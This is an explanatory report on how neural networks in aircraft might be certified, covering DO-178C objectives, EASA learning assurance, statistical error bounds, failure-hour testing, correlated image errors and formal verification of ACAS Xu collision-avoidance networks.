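The fourth objective that depends on the two-network design concerns derived requirements, which are details that designers add without basing them on a higher-level requirement. These four objectives are a large part of how engineers find unintended behaviour. In the sign classifier, the engineers rely on the other network to produce a different output when one network behaves in an unintended way, rather than searching for such behaviour inside either network.

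The study offers a partial substitute for traceability. The engineers treated the data sets as high-level requirements and tagged each image with the conditions it was meant to cover. Their software counted the images for each condition. Of 552 images, 228 show fair weather, 108 rain, 96 fog and 48 snow. These add up to 480, so at least 72 images have no weather tag. A reviewer can find such a gap in the table within minutes. However, the links run from requirements to images, and nobody can follow them into the weights.

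EASA might not accept that two level D networks can make up a level C system. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not allow a lower assurance level simply because a machine-learning component is part of a larger system. If EASA applies this to redundant networks, each network would have to meet level C by itself, and the four objectives would again be unresolved.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes another level C example, a network that finds runways. From their safety analysis, its developers derived a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, so the network has to meet a numerical target as well as a list of objectives. They also trained it on every runway where it would be used, but the light at those runways can still differ from the light in the training images. By January 2024, such work had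 gone no further than level C. *DEM* (2024) noted that researchers had discussed certifying networks at levels D and C but that none had reached level A.

### The Overarching Properties

Instead of working through a list of objectives, a developer can argue directly that a product is fit to fly. A working group developed the Overarching Properties for this purpose together with NASA and the FAA. There are three of them:

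- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour they want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

The developer breaks each property down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A defeater is a gap that undermines the argument, such as a necessary claim that the developer cannot support.

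Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, wrote such an argument for ADIMA, a system that identifies the lamps connected to an aircraft computer. ADIMA applies a series of currents to a connected LED, measures the voltages and works out the LED's colour from the resulting curve, not from an image. The engineers considered it for cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. They measured 20 LEDs in each of four colours, 20 times per LED, which gave 1,600 curves.

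ADIMA uses two small networks. One identifies the colour. The other, an autoencoder, compresses each curve to very few numbers and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the device is unlike those in the training data.

The colour network classified all the training and validation data correctly. When the engineers connected a motor or left the socket empty, it still output a colour every time, usually with 100 per cent confidence. Operating another device as if it were an LED could start a fire, so Luettig and colleagues rate this as potentially catastrophic. The autoencoder detected the motors and empty sockets but missed a different type of green LED in a later test, because that LED behaved like an ordinary blue one.

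The argument for the emergency lighting version had these defeaters:

- **Definition of the ODD.** The engineers listed everything they thought could affect the curve, but could not prove that the list was complete.
- **Representativeness of the ODD.** They could not show that their data covered the conditions adequately, especially rare combinations.
- **Choice of model.** It was unclear which training settings and which analyses a reviewer would need in order to judge the network.
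- **Devices outside the ODD.** No guidance exists for listing every wrong device that someone might connect.
- **Coverage metrics.** No accepted measure shows when there is enough test data.
- **Unintended behaviour.** They could not be certain that they had thought of every possible cause.

Most of these concern intent, which is consistent with the difficulty of using training data in place of requirements. They are also more worrying for cameras than for ADIMA. An LED curve is a short list of voltages. An engineer can name most of the things that affect it, such as temperature, age and cable length, but nobody could do that for a picture of an airport.

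Luettig and colleagues also applied the objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper. They found the work similar to following DO-178C, except that the number of EASA objectives hardly changes between level A and level D. A network that passes at level D under DO-178C because the difficult objectives do not apply at that level would not get the same relief under EASA's scheme. Luettig and colleagues treat ADIMA's weights as a parameter file, a classification that the level D analysis had avoided.

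### Are the existing rules enough?

The argument for applying the existing rules is strongest for a small, frozen network at level D. Level D does not require proof that the detailed design is sound, even for handwritten software. The developer tests the finished program against its high-level requirements, and the authority accepts the remaining risk because a failure would have little effect. It seems reasonable to treat a network the same way if it passes the same tests in the same role.

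Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, go further and say that developers can already certify frozen and tested networks, provided that people have written requirements for the function and that tests reach the coverage the standard requires. The applications they call ready include those with so few possible inputs that a computer can test every one. A surrogate with a few inputs that vary in fixed steps might qualify, but the sign classifier could not, because each of its small pictures contains 49,152 numbers.

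The FAA has also approved an issue paper, a document that records how an applicant will show compliance, for Collins's level D cruise-altitude network. The approval process began from the existing rules, but Collins still had to supply evidence that DO-178C does not mention, including the network's ODD and how the company collected the training data. This precedent is stronger evidence that the existing procedures can be used than that the existing objectives are sufficient.

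The main objection is that a network can meet an objective without providing the assurance the objective was meant to give. Dmitriev and colleagues raise this point themselves about structural coverage in their level D analysis. They cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input exercised all of a network's code, and call such coverage achievable but "not representative". They reply that developers need to do additional work to find unintended behaviour. At level D they claim no credit for structural coverage, and in the level C study they rely on the second network instead of reporting 100 per cent coverage, which would be easy to reach.

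That reply is fair for structural coverage, but the same problem affects objectives that the engineers count as met. The sign classifier's system requirements include recognising signs up to 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side. If a picture 128 pixels wide covers those 40 degrees, a sign one metre high at 75 metres is only two to four pixels high, depending on the camera's proportions. The network's requirements cover only signs 10 to 30 pixels high. DO-178C has an objective that software requirements comply with system requirements, which is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. Dmitriev and colleagues count it as automatically satisfied because the network's requirements serve as both in their workflow.

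The level C study kept the earlier requirements, but its data requirements cover distances of only 10 to 16 metres. An aeroplane taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the system first recognised a holding sign at 16 metres, the aeroplane would brake too late to stop before the sign. The engineers say they chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, so this is not a flaw in a real product. In a real project, the aircraft manufacturer and the people doing the safety assessment could question the numbers. Even so, the mismatch went unnoticed in a review of every relevant objective.

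Companies largely agree about these weaknesses. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three such companies, list the same problems with requirements, traceability and coverage, and report that both the FAA and EASA accept the industry's account of these problems. The two agencies disagree about what to do next. EASA prefers to write general guidance before it approves products, while the FAA prefers to work out what evidence is needed on individual projects, keeping existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate.

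The FAA is also concerned that the planned industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, concentrates on the development process rather than the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the finished network meets them. The sign classifier studies give little such evidence. They mainly show that a team can carry out and document most of the required activities.

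The sign classifier's developers judged its compliance themselves, with no review by an authority. Schumann (2022) presented the classifier to the group drafting the new standard in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, and acknowledged that machine learning then had "no recognized means of compliance", even at low criticality.

The studies also give no failure rate for the classifier in service. The camera is supposed to take at least ten pictures a second, so a network that misread one picture in 200 would make a mistake about every 20 seconds while signs were in view. The next picture would usually correct an isolated mistake, but several mistakes in a row, because of a low sun or a damaged sign, could make the system miss a sign altogether. Both patterns of mistakes would give the same average score over separate test images.

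## Statistical evidence: learning assurance and how much testing can show

Developers have to estimate a camera function's failure rate from data. EASA and Daedalean developed a process for this in two joint studies, one on landing guidance (July 2019 to March 2020) and one on traffic detection (July 2020 to May 2021). They call the process learning assurance, meaning planned work to justify confidence in a network's data, training and performance. EASA regarded the first study as a major first step towards defining it.

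### From a V to a W

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, then for its hardware and software, until programmers can write code. Going up the right side, they test the code, then the system and finally the aircraft, each against the requirements at the same height on the left.

The V has no steps for collecting images or training a network, so the studies turned it into a W. Engineers go down the first half of the W to train the network and up to check the result, then down the second half to build the version that will fly and up to verify it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, which for the traffic detector are roughly as follows.

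1. Engineers write the system's requirements in the conventional way. The detector must report the position of each nearby aircraft and the time to a possible collision.
2. They state the operating conditions. These include clear weather, daylight from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, a height of at least 300 feet above the ground, and roll angles up to 60 degrees.
3. They collect and label images that match the requirements, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
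4. Before training, they choose the measures of error, the candidate architectures and the rule for picking a winner.
5. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation set until one remains.
6. They run the winner on the test set, estimate how it will perform on new images, and pass its failures to the people doing the safety assessment.
7. They convert the network for the flight computer.
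8. On that computer, they check its speed, memory use and accuracy.
9. They check independently that the data matched the requirements and that the team used it correctly. Ordinary system tests follow.

In the W-shaped process, testing the sign classifier and retraining it when it fails belongs in the fifth step. This cycle should use the validation images so that the test images remain new to the network.

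*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports on Daedalean's later project with the FAA. Daedalean says the project evaluated whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA's intent for future certification policy.

### Moving the network to the flight computer

The traffic detector's camera takes 12-megapixel pictures. Conventional software cuts each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels instead of shrinking it, because shrinking would reduce the already small number of pixels that show a distant aircraft. A picture of 4,290 by 2,800 pixels needs 54 tiles. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector handling six such pictures a second needs about ten trillion operations per second and may have about 100 million weights.

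In 2021, the ordinary processors that came with approval evidence were too slow for this. Graphics processors were fast enough, but their manufacturers kept much of the design and driver software secret, which makes it hard for anyone else to show how they behave. Programmable or custom-made chips give the developer more control, but the developer must then design and verify their logic.

The network therefore trains on one kind of computer and flies on another, and the two may not give identical answers. Software libraries can treat the edge of a picture differently, and the last digits may vary. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, makes a larger change. A common method converts a number x to a whole number

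Q(x) = round(x / s) − z, with s = (β − α) / (2ᵇ − 1),

where α and β are the ends of the range to cover, b is the number of bits, s is the size of one step and z shifts the zero point. For weights between −1 and 1 stored in 8 bits, with z = 0, the step is 2/255, or about 0.0078. A weight of 0.5 becomes 64, which converts back to about 0.502. The error is tiny, but a large network has millions of such errors, and together they can move a faint aircraft below the detection threshold.

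Pruning, which removes connections or whole filters, also changes the network. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment on small everyday pictures in which pruning removed about 30 per cent of a network's calculations and its error rate fell from 6.75 to 6.60 per cent. Although the error rate barely changed, the pruned network could still have failed on different pictures than the original network did.

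How much of the earlier evidence still applies after conversion depends on what the developer can prove about the difference between the original and converted networks. If the two agree on every image, all of it applies. If they never differ by more than one pixel, a network that was accurate to three pixels is still accurate to four. If they give different answers on at most 0.5 per cent of images, an error rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 1.5 per cent. Cima and colleagues doubt that developers can prove the stronger guarantees after heavy quantisation or pruning.

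If quantisation or pruning needs further training, they recommend doing it during the original training. They also recommend measuring the finished network's error again on the flight computer, so that the guarantee applies to the version that will fly. This second measurement also helps because the training software is hard to verify. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ and 3,000 Python source files. If a bug in those files damages the weights, the damage should appear in the measured error.

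Cima and colleagues worry that flight hardware may be too slow to run large data sets. This seems manageable, since a computer that handles 54 tiles six times a second would process a million test tiles in about 51 minutes. A more serious limit is that measuring the error again can reveal only damage that affects results on the test images, so a conversion fault that appears only with an unusual pattern of brightness could remain hidden.

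### What a generalisation bound guarantees

The error on the training images is usually lower than the error on new ones, because training adjusted the weights to fit those images. The difference is the generalisation gap. Statistical learning theory can limit it without testing any new images. In the classical version, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

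E_true ≤ E_measured + √[ (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ].

- E_true is the average error over all the images that flights in the operating domain would produce, in the proportions in which they would produce them.
- E_measured is the average error on the training images.
- n is the number of training images.
- d is the VC dimension, a measure of the architecture's complexity. It is the largest number of examples for which some choice of weights could reproduce any set of yes-or-no labels, including random ones.
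- δ is the accepted chance that the sample was so unlucky that the inequality is false.

The second term gets smaller with larger n and bigger with larger d. Versions of the formula differ in their constant factors, so the values below, for δ = 0.01, show only the rough scale.

| Complexity d | Images n | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 23 percentage points |
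| 1,000 | 10 million | 3 percentage points |
| 1 million | 10 million | 55 percentage points |

For a common type of network with W weights in L layers, d grows roughly as W × L × ln W. Ignoring the constant factor, d is about 900,000 for the small collision-avoidance network with 13,305 adjustable numbers, and about 90 billion for an image network with 100 million weights in 50 layers. The theory gives no useful limit when there are fewer images than d, and labelling 90 billion images is impractical.

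The bound is so loose because it covers every possible source of images and every set of weights the architecture could have, including those that memorise the training images. Training on real photographs usually finds much better weights than the worst case, but the formula does not take the training process into account.

EASA later commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to research whether such bounds work in practice. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out, finishing in 2024. In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report testing several kinds of bound on small examples and then on aviation tasks. Some bounds gave precise limits on the gap for networks of moderate size, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds are therefore more useful for surrogates, which are usually small, than for camera functions,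 which usually need deep networks.

A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. If engineers fix the network before they look at m independent test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ

E_true ≤ E_test + √[ ln(1/δ) / (2m) ].

The margin no longer depends on the complexity d, because the test concerns one network and not every network the architecture allows. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, even for a network with 100 million weights. If the engineers test k networks and keep the best, ln(k/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and for 20 networks the margin rises to about 2 points. This correction applies only if they chose all 20 before testing, so it does not cover a team that studies its failures on the test images and retrains to remove them.

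These formulas limit a network's average error rate, with a stated chance of being wrong. A network with an average error of 1 per cent could still make all its errors on helicopters. The formulas also assume that the images in the sample and the images in flight are independent draws from the same source. Cima and colleagues' claim that correct data and learning assurance provide "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system" is therefore too strong.

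Suppose a network makes errors on 1 per cent of clear images and 8 per cent of hazy ones. If a tenth of the test images are hazy, its average error is 1.7 per cent. With a million test images, the margin is 0.15 percentage points, so the upper limit on its average error is about 1.85 per cent. If the aircraft then flies where 30 per cent of images are hazy, the actual error is 3.1 per cent. Adding more test images in the original proportions would only bring the limit closer to 1.7 per cent.

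Independence fails because images from one approach resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with

n_effective = n / [1 + (c − 1)ρ],

where c is the number of images per cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors within it. Take 200 approaches with 500 images each. If ρ is 0.2, the 100,000 images carry about as much information on the error rate as 992 independent ones. The developer would do better to record more approaches than to save more images from each.

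### Arguing that the images cover the domain

A tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and nobody can specify the distribution of real aerial photographs over that many dimensions. Engineers therefore compare the data with the operating domain using a few quantities that they can record or compute for every image. Some describe the scene, such as altitude, the sun's position and the size of the other aircraft. Others describe the image itself, and for these Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are.

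For each quantity, engineers state the range and distribution they expect in flight and check that the data set matches. For traffic detection, it makes sense to do this for parts of the picture as well as the whole, since a small aircraft may be in a dark corner of a bright image. Engineers also have to watch for corrections that hide a problem, such as software that brightens a very dark picture to a normal average brightness but cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

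A mismatch in any of these quantities shows that the data set is unrepresentative, but a data set can match in all of them and still be unrepresentative. For example, a collection of traffic images could have the right mix of altitudes, sun angles and brightness but contain only white aeroplanes. It would pass every check unless paint colour was one of the quantities compared.

An autoencoder, the type of network that ADIMA used to reject unfamiliar devices, can reduce the dependence on people's lists by summarising each picture in a few numbers. It may respond to features that nobody thought to name, but engineers cannot easily tell what the numbers mean or how they should be distributed. Engineers can also reduce this dependence by studying which features the trained detector relies on. Cima and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises helicopters by a company logo, which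 would suggest that the training images came from too few operators.

The MLEAP researchers looked for tools to measure completeness (whether the data include every relevant condition) and representativeness (whether the conditions appear in the right proportions). They identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties, reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods on tables of numbers and on images. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors. Most tools were built for other purposes and give indirect signs, such as how similar the samples are, which an expert has to interpret.

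Belkacem and colleagues explain that an objective measurement would require knowing the full extent and distribution of whatever the data should represent. For a camera, that means knowing everything it might see and how often, and developers used a network because they lacked that knowledge. Belkacem and colleagues still found the methods useful for organising a review. They recommend first using the ODD to decide which data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is missing.

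They also describe a conflict between the two properties. Suppose low-sun glare affects one image in 1,000. A representative test set of 10,000 images contains about ten with glare. Even if the network gets all ten right, its error rate in glare could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To learn more, engineers have to add glare images until the set no longer has natural proportions. They can correct the average afterwards by weighting each condition,

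E_true = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + …,

where wᵢ is the share of flight images in condition i and Eᵢ is the error measured there. The correction is simple, but it needs reliable values for the shares.

MLEAP's tasks were speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of damage on aircraft surfaces and collision avoidance for drones. None of them involved a camera on an aircraft, so the project's findings on images come from inspection pictures and public data sets. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would draw on MLEAP to complete its list of acceptable ways to meet its objectives. MLEAP gave EASA a structured way to discuss data quality, but no measurement with a pass mark.

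### Counting failure-free hours

A developer could avoid many of these problems by simply flying the system and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p per hour and the hours are independent, the chance of no failures in n hours is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of n hours without a failure would be less than 5 per cent.

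| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A trial of 1,200 hours without a failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.0025 per hour, or one failure in 400 hours, which would not meet even the target for a minor failure condition. A single failure in n hours raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer aiming for 10⁻⁵ per hour would need about 474,000 hours in total. If the developer then retrained the network to prevent that failure, the earlier hours would be evidence about a network no longer in use.

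Counting pictures instead of hours does not make the evidence stronger, even if every picture is independent of the others. At six pictures a second, 1,200 hours produce about 26 million pictures. If none leads to a failure, the limit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per picture. This looks close to the target for a hazardous condition, but that target is per hour. An hour has 21,600 pictures, so the limit is again 0.0025 per hour.

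The system may also have nothing to do for many of the hours. If a traffic detector meets another aircraft once every ten hours, 1,200 hours include 120 encounters. Detecting all 120 would put an upper limit of about 2.5 per cent on the chance of missing an aircraft in any one encounter. Hours over empty countryside provide evidence about false alarms but none about missed aircraft.

The table shows that the most serious failure conditions require the most test hours. A fleet could collect 300,000 hours in a year while the system runs in the background or gives optional advice, provided that its failures can be reliably recognised and the network does not change. No trial before approval could reach 3 billion hours. Conventional software could not pass such a test either, and DO-178C does not require it.

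### Why successive pictures are not separate trials

A camera function acts on a series of pictures. In the traffic detector, conventional software links detections from successive pictures into a track. The software holds back a new track until later pictures confirm it, and if the network briefly misses an aircraft, the software estimates the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. So a developer might argue that even a fairly poor network is safe, because the function would lose an aircraft only if the network missed it many times in a row.

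Suppose the network misses an aircraft in 10 per cent of pictures, and the system fails if it misses five in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for a given set of five is

0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵.

If the misses are fully correlated, so that a network that misses the first picture always misses the next four, the probability of missing all five is 0.1. Both systems have the same average score, but the second fails 10,000 times as often as the first.

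Real misses are probably somewhere in between. Say that 5 per cent of aircraft are hard to see, perhaps because they are pale and in front of cloud, and the network misses them in 90 per cent of pictures. It misses the others in about 5.8 per cent, which keeps the overall rate at 10 per cent. The probability of five misses in a row is then

0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95 × 0.058⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3,000 times the independent figure. Nearly all of it comes from the aircraft that are hard to see. Waiting for ten pictures instead of five would reduce the probability only to about 0.017, while the other aircraft came closer.

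Correlation is likely because the light, the background and the other aircraft's shape hardly change over five pictures, which span less than a second at six per second. The correlation weakens as the aircraft appears larger, so the network may well detect it eventually, but perhaps too late to turn away.

False alarms follow the same pattern. The detector examines about 1.2 million tiles an hour, so one false detection per million tiles would produce more than one an hour on average. The tracking software can discard a speck of noise that appears in one picture but not the next, but it is less able to discard a distant rock face that looks like an aircraft from every angle for 20 seconds.

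A developer therefore needs to measure failures over whole encounters or approaches. The developer should test the system on complete image sequences and report how many aircraft it detected in time, rather than how many individual images the network got right.

### Meeting the target with the whole system

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, which usually occurs only after several things go wrong. No rule requires the network to meet that target by itself. Cima and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the entire system in its operating conditions, not of a single sensor or controller. In their design, the camera supplements the aircraft's existing collision-avoidance equipment.

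The calculation for such a system multiplies the probabilities along a chain. Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course, with no working transponder, once in 100,000 hours. The detector misses 3 per cent of such aircraft, and the pilot fails to see one in ten of those it misses. The rate of undetected conflicts is

10⁻⁵ × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The values are invented, but they show how a network with an ordinary error rate can be part of a system with a low failure rate. They also lead to feasible tests. Showing that the detector misses no more than 3 per cent takes about 100 independent encounters without a miss, which a company could stage with a second aircraft. The level C runway network, which is permitted a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach, would need about 30,000 successful approaches.

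This is a good reply to anyone who demands billions of hours of testing for the network alone. But the probabilities can only be multiplied if each one is conditional on the failures before it in the chain. The pilot and the camera both rely on visible light, so a pale aircraft in front of cloud is hard for both to see. If the pilot misses 50% of the aircraft that the detector misses, the rate rises fivefold, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Staged encounters can also make the risk look lower than it is if the second aircraft is always the same type, in good weather, with a pilot who knows when to look.

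Developers still need evidence about the network even if they add equipment to catch its mistakes. Cima and colleagues oppose giving the network a low assurance level just because a separate monitor supervises it. Recognising a missed aircraft may be as hard as detecting it, and even a perfect monitor could only report that the detector had failed, not make it work more often.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on whether a pilot or the aircraft itself acts on the detector's output. Cima and colleagues also consider using the same detector on a fully autonomous aircraft. In the example above, no pilot could then see what the detector missed, so the rate would rise to 3 × 10⁻⁷. To reach 10⁻⁹ without other equipment, the detector could miss at most one aircraft in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

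## Mathematical proof: what can be shown for calculations and for images

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. It needs no assumption about which inputs are common or whether test cases are independent. But engineers must specify both the property and the set, which is much easier for a surrogate than for a function that processes camera images. Much of the research has therefore used a surrogate for the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

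### The ACAS Xu tables and their replacement

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the table that ACAS Xu uses for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven quantities define an encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction in which it lies
- the direction in which it is heading
- the speed of the system's own aircraft
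- the speed of the other aircraft
- the time until the two lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The table holds five scores for each of 120 million combinations of the seven quantities. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers reduced the table by a factor of about 180. Julian and colleagues estimate that older avionics computers would need a version smaller than 120 megabytes.

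Their first replacement was a single network of 2.4 megabytes. Its advisory differed from the table's in about 2 per cent of the combinations, and it took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They then divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories, which left each network with five inputs. Only one network has to run for each situation, so the array is about 3 per cent faster than the table. Published versions of these networks have six layers of 45 or 50 units.

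Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. With the table, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The first set of 45 networks raised it by a quarter, to 1.85 × 10⁻⁴. After changes to the training, it fell to 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, slightly better than with the table. A network can outperform its reference table because its scores vary smoothly, whereas the table jumps from one entry to the next. But Julian and colleagues accept that simulating millions of situations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every possible situation, and suggest formal verification for that.

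### How a verifier handles ReLU units

The units in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z). A unit is on if z is positive and off otherwise.

If an engineer knew which units were on, the network would reduce to multiplication by constants and addition. Finding its largest output over a range of inputs would then be a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers calculate bounds that rule out most of these patterns without examining them.

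A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Let both inputs, x₁ and x₂, range from −1 to 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 2.

1. Calculate bounds. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and y is at most 4. This is true but too weak, because it assumes that both units can reach their maximum for the same input.
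2. Split on h₁ and suppose it is off. Then y = h₂, which is at most 2. The claim holds, whether h₂ is on or off.
3. Suppose h₁ is on. Then y = x₁ + x₂ + h₂, for which the simple bound is still 4, so split on h₂ as well.
4. If h₂ is off, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
5. If h₂ is on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so three short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs. The bound in step 2 made a fourth calculation unnecessary. If the claim had been that y stays below 1.9, step 5 would have led to the counterexample x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 2.

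Narrow input ranges make verification easier. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums are at least 0.1, so both units are always on and the verifier doesn't have to split.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to the ACAS Xu networks and proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Its program, also called Reluplex, extends a standard method for linear programming. The program temporarily lets a unit's output differ from max(0, z), tries to repair the difference, and splits on a unit only after five repairs. Once it had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

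### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including those below. In their networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
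| If the other aircraft is straight ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

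The 35 failures came from a problem with the property. The networks are biased towards their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may score "clear of conflict" poorly even when the other aircraft is far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. The failure in the last row was a real error, since the network's output differed from the table. The researchers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

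These proofs cover selected situations, and they concern which advisory is given rather than whether the aircraft avoid a collision. An aircraft could receive a turn advisory in every head-on encounter and still collide because the turn came too late. To rule that out, engineers also have to model how both aircraft move after each advisory.

### Verification tools since then

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, which includes 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a combined time limit of six hours for the same number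 of problems, an average of less than two minutes each. Reluplex needed nearly three hours per network for the first property in the table above. The newer tools also use graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the difference.

Engineers can also now express more kinds of property, including those that compare two runs of the same network. One example is the requirement that a higher speed must never shorten the predicted stopping distance. The competition's old file format could not describe such comparisons, but the format released in 2026 can. The 2026 competition included 50 questions of this type about ACAS Xu networks.

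Rounding is still a problem because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds every result. Katz and colleagues tracked the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex and corrected it when it grew too large, but said that this did not make the proofs fully sound. In 2026 the competition's organisers still had to write a special rule for counterexamples that depend on differences of less than 10⁻⁴ in the output. A flight computer that stores weights in 8 bits rounds much more coarsely than that, so the developer should verify the network after this conversion, preferably with some margin.

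A verifier can also contain programming errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Over two months, an AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the tool that took second place in 2026. An aviation authority would need a reason to trust such a program's proofs. Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017 that verifiers should produce proofs that a separate program can check.

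### Safety nets

A developer might want to guarantee that a surrogate always gives the same advisory as the table. For a network that disagrees with the table in 2 per cent of situations, this is simply false. A safety net makes it true by storing the exceptions:

1. Train the network on the whole table.
2. Run it on every situation in the table and compare the advisories.
3. Store the correct advisory for each situation where the network is wrong.
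4. In flight, look for the current situation among the stored exceptions. If it is there, use the stored advisory. Otherwise, use the network's.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
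| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.)

Even a bad network is safe in this design, because the exceptions correct all its errors, but it needs more memory to store them. The networks that left the fewest exceptions had three to five layers of 50 to 100 units. Overfitting is also harmless, since the training data contain every situation the network will ever have to handle. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalisation more convincingly than a statistical bound does, because the generalisation gap is zero.

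The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but HCAS and VCAS perform a much smaller task. Their safety nets store only the best advisory for each situation, not the scores, and a plain table could do that with one byte per situation. For HCAS, the table would take 40 × 53,792 bytes, or about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its safety net. For VCAS, it would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of its safety net.

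In general, suppose the table has N situations, the network takes up W bytes and is wrong in a fraction m of the situations, and each exception needs b bytes. The safety net is smaller than the plain table if

W + mNb < N.

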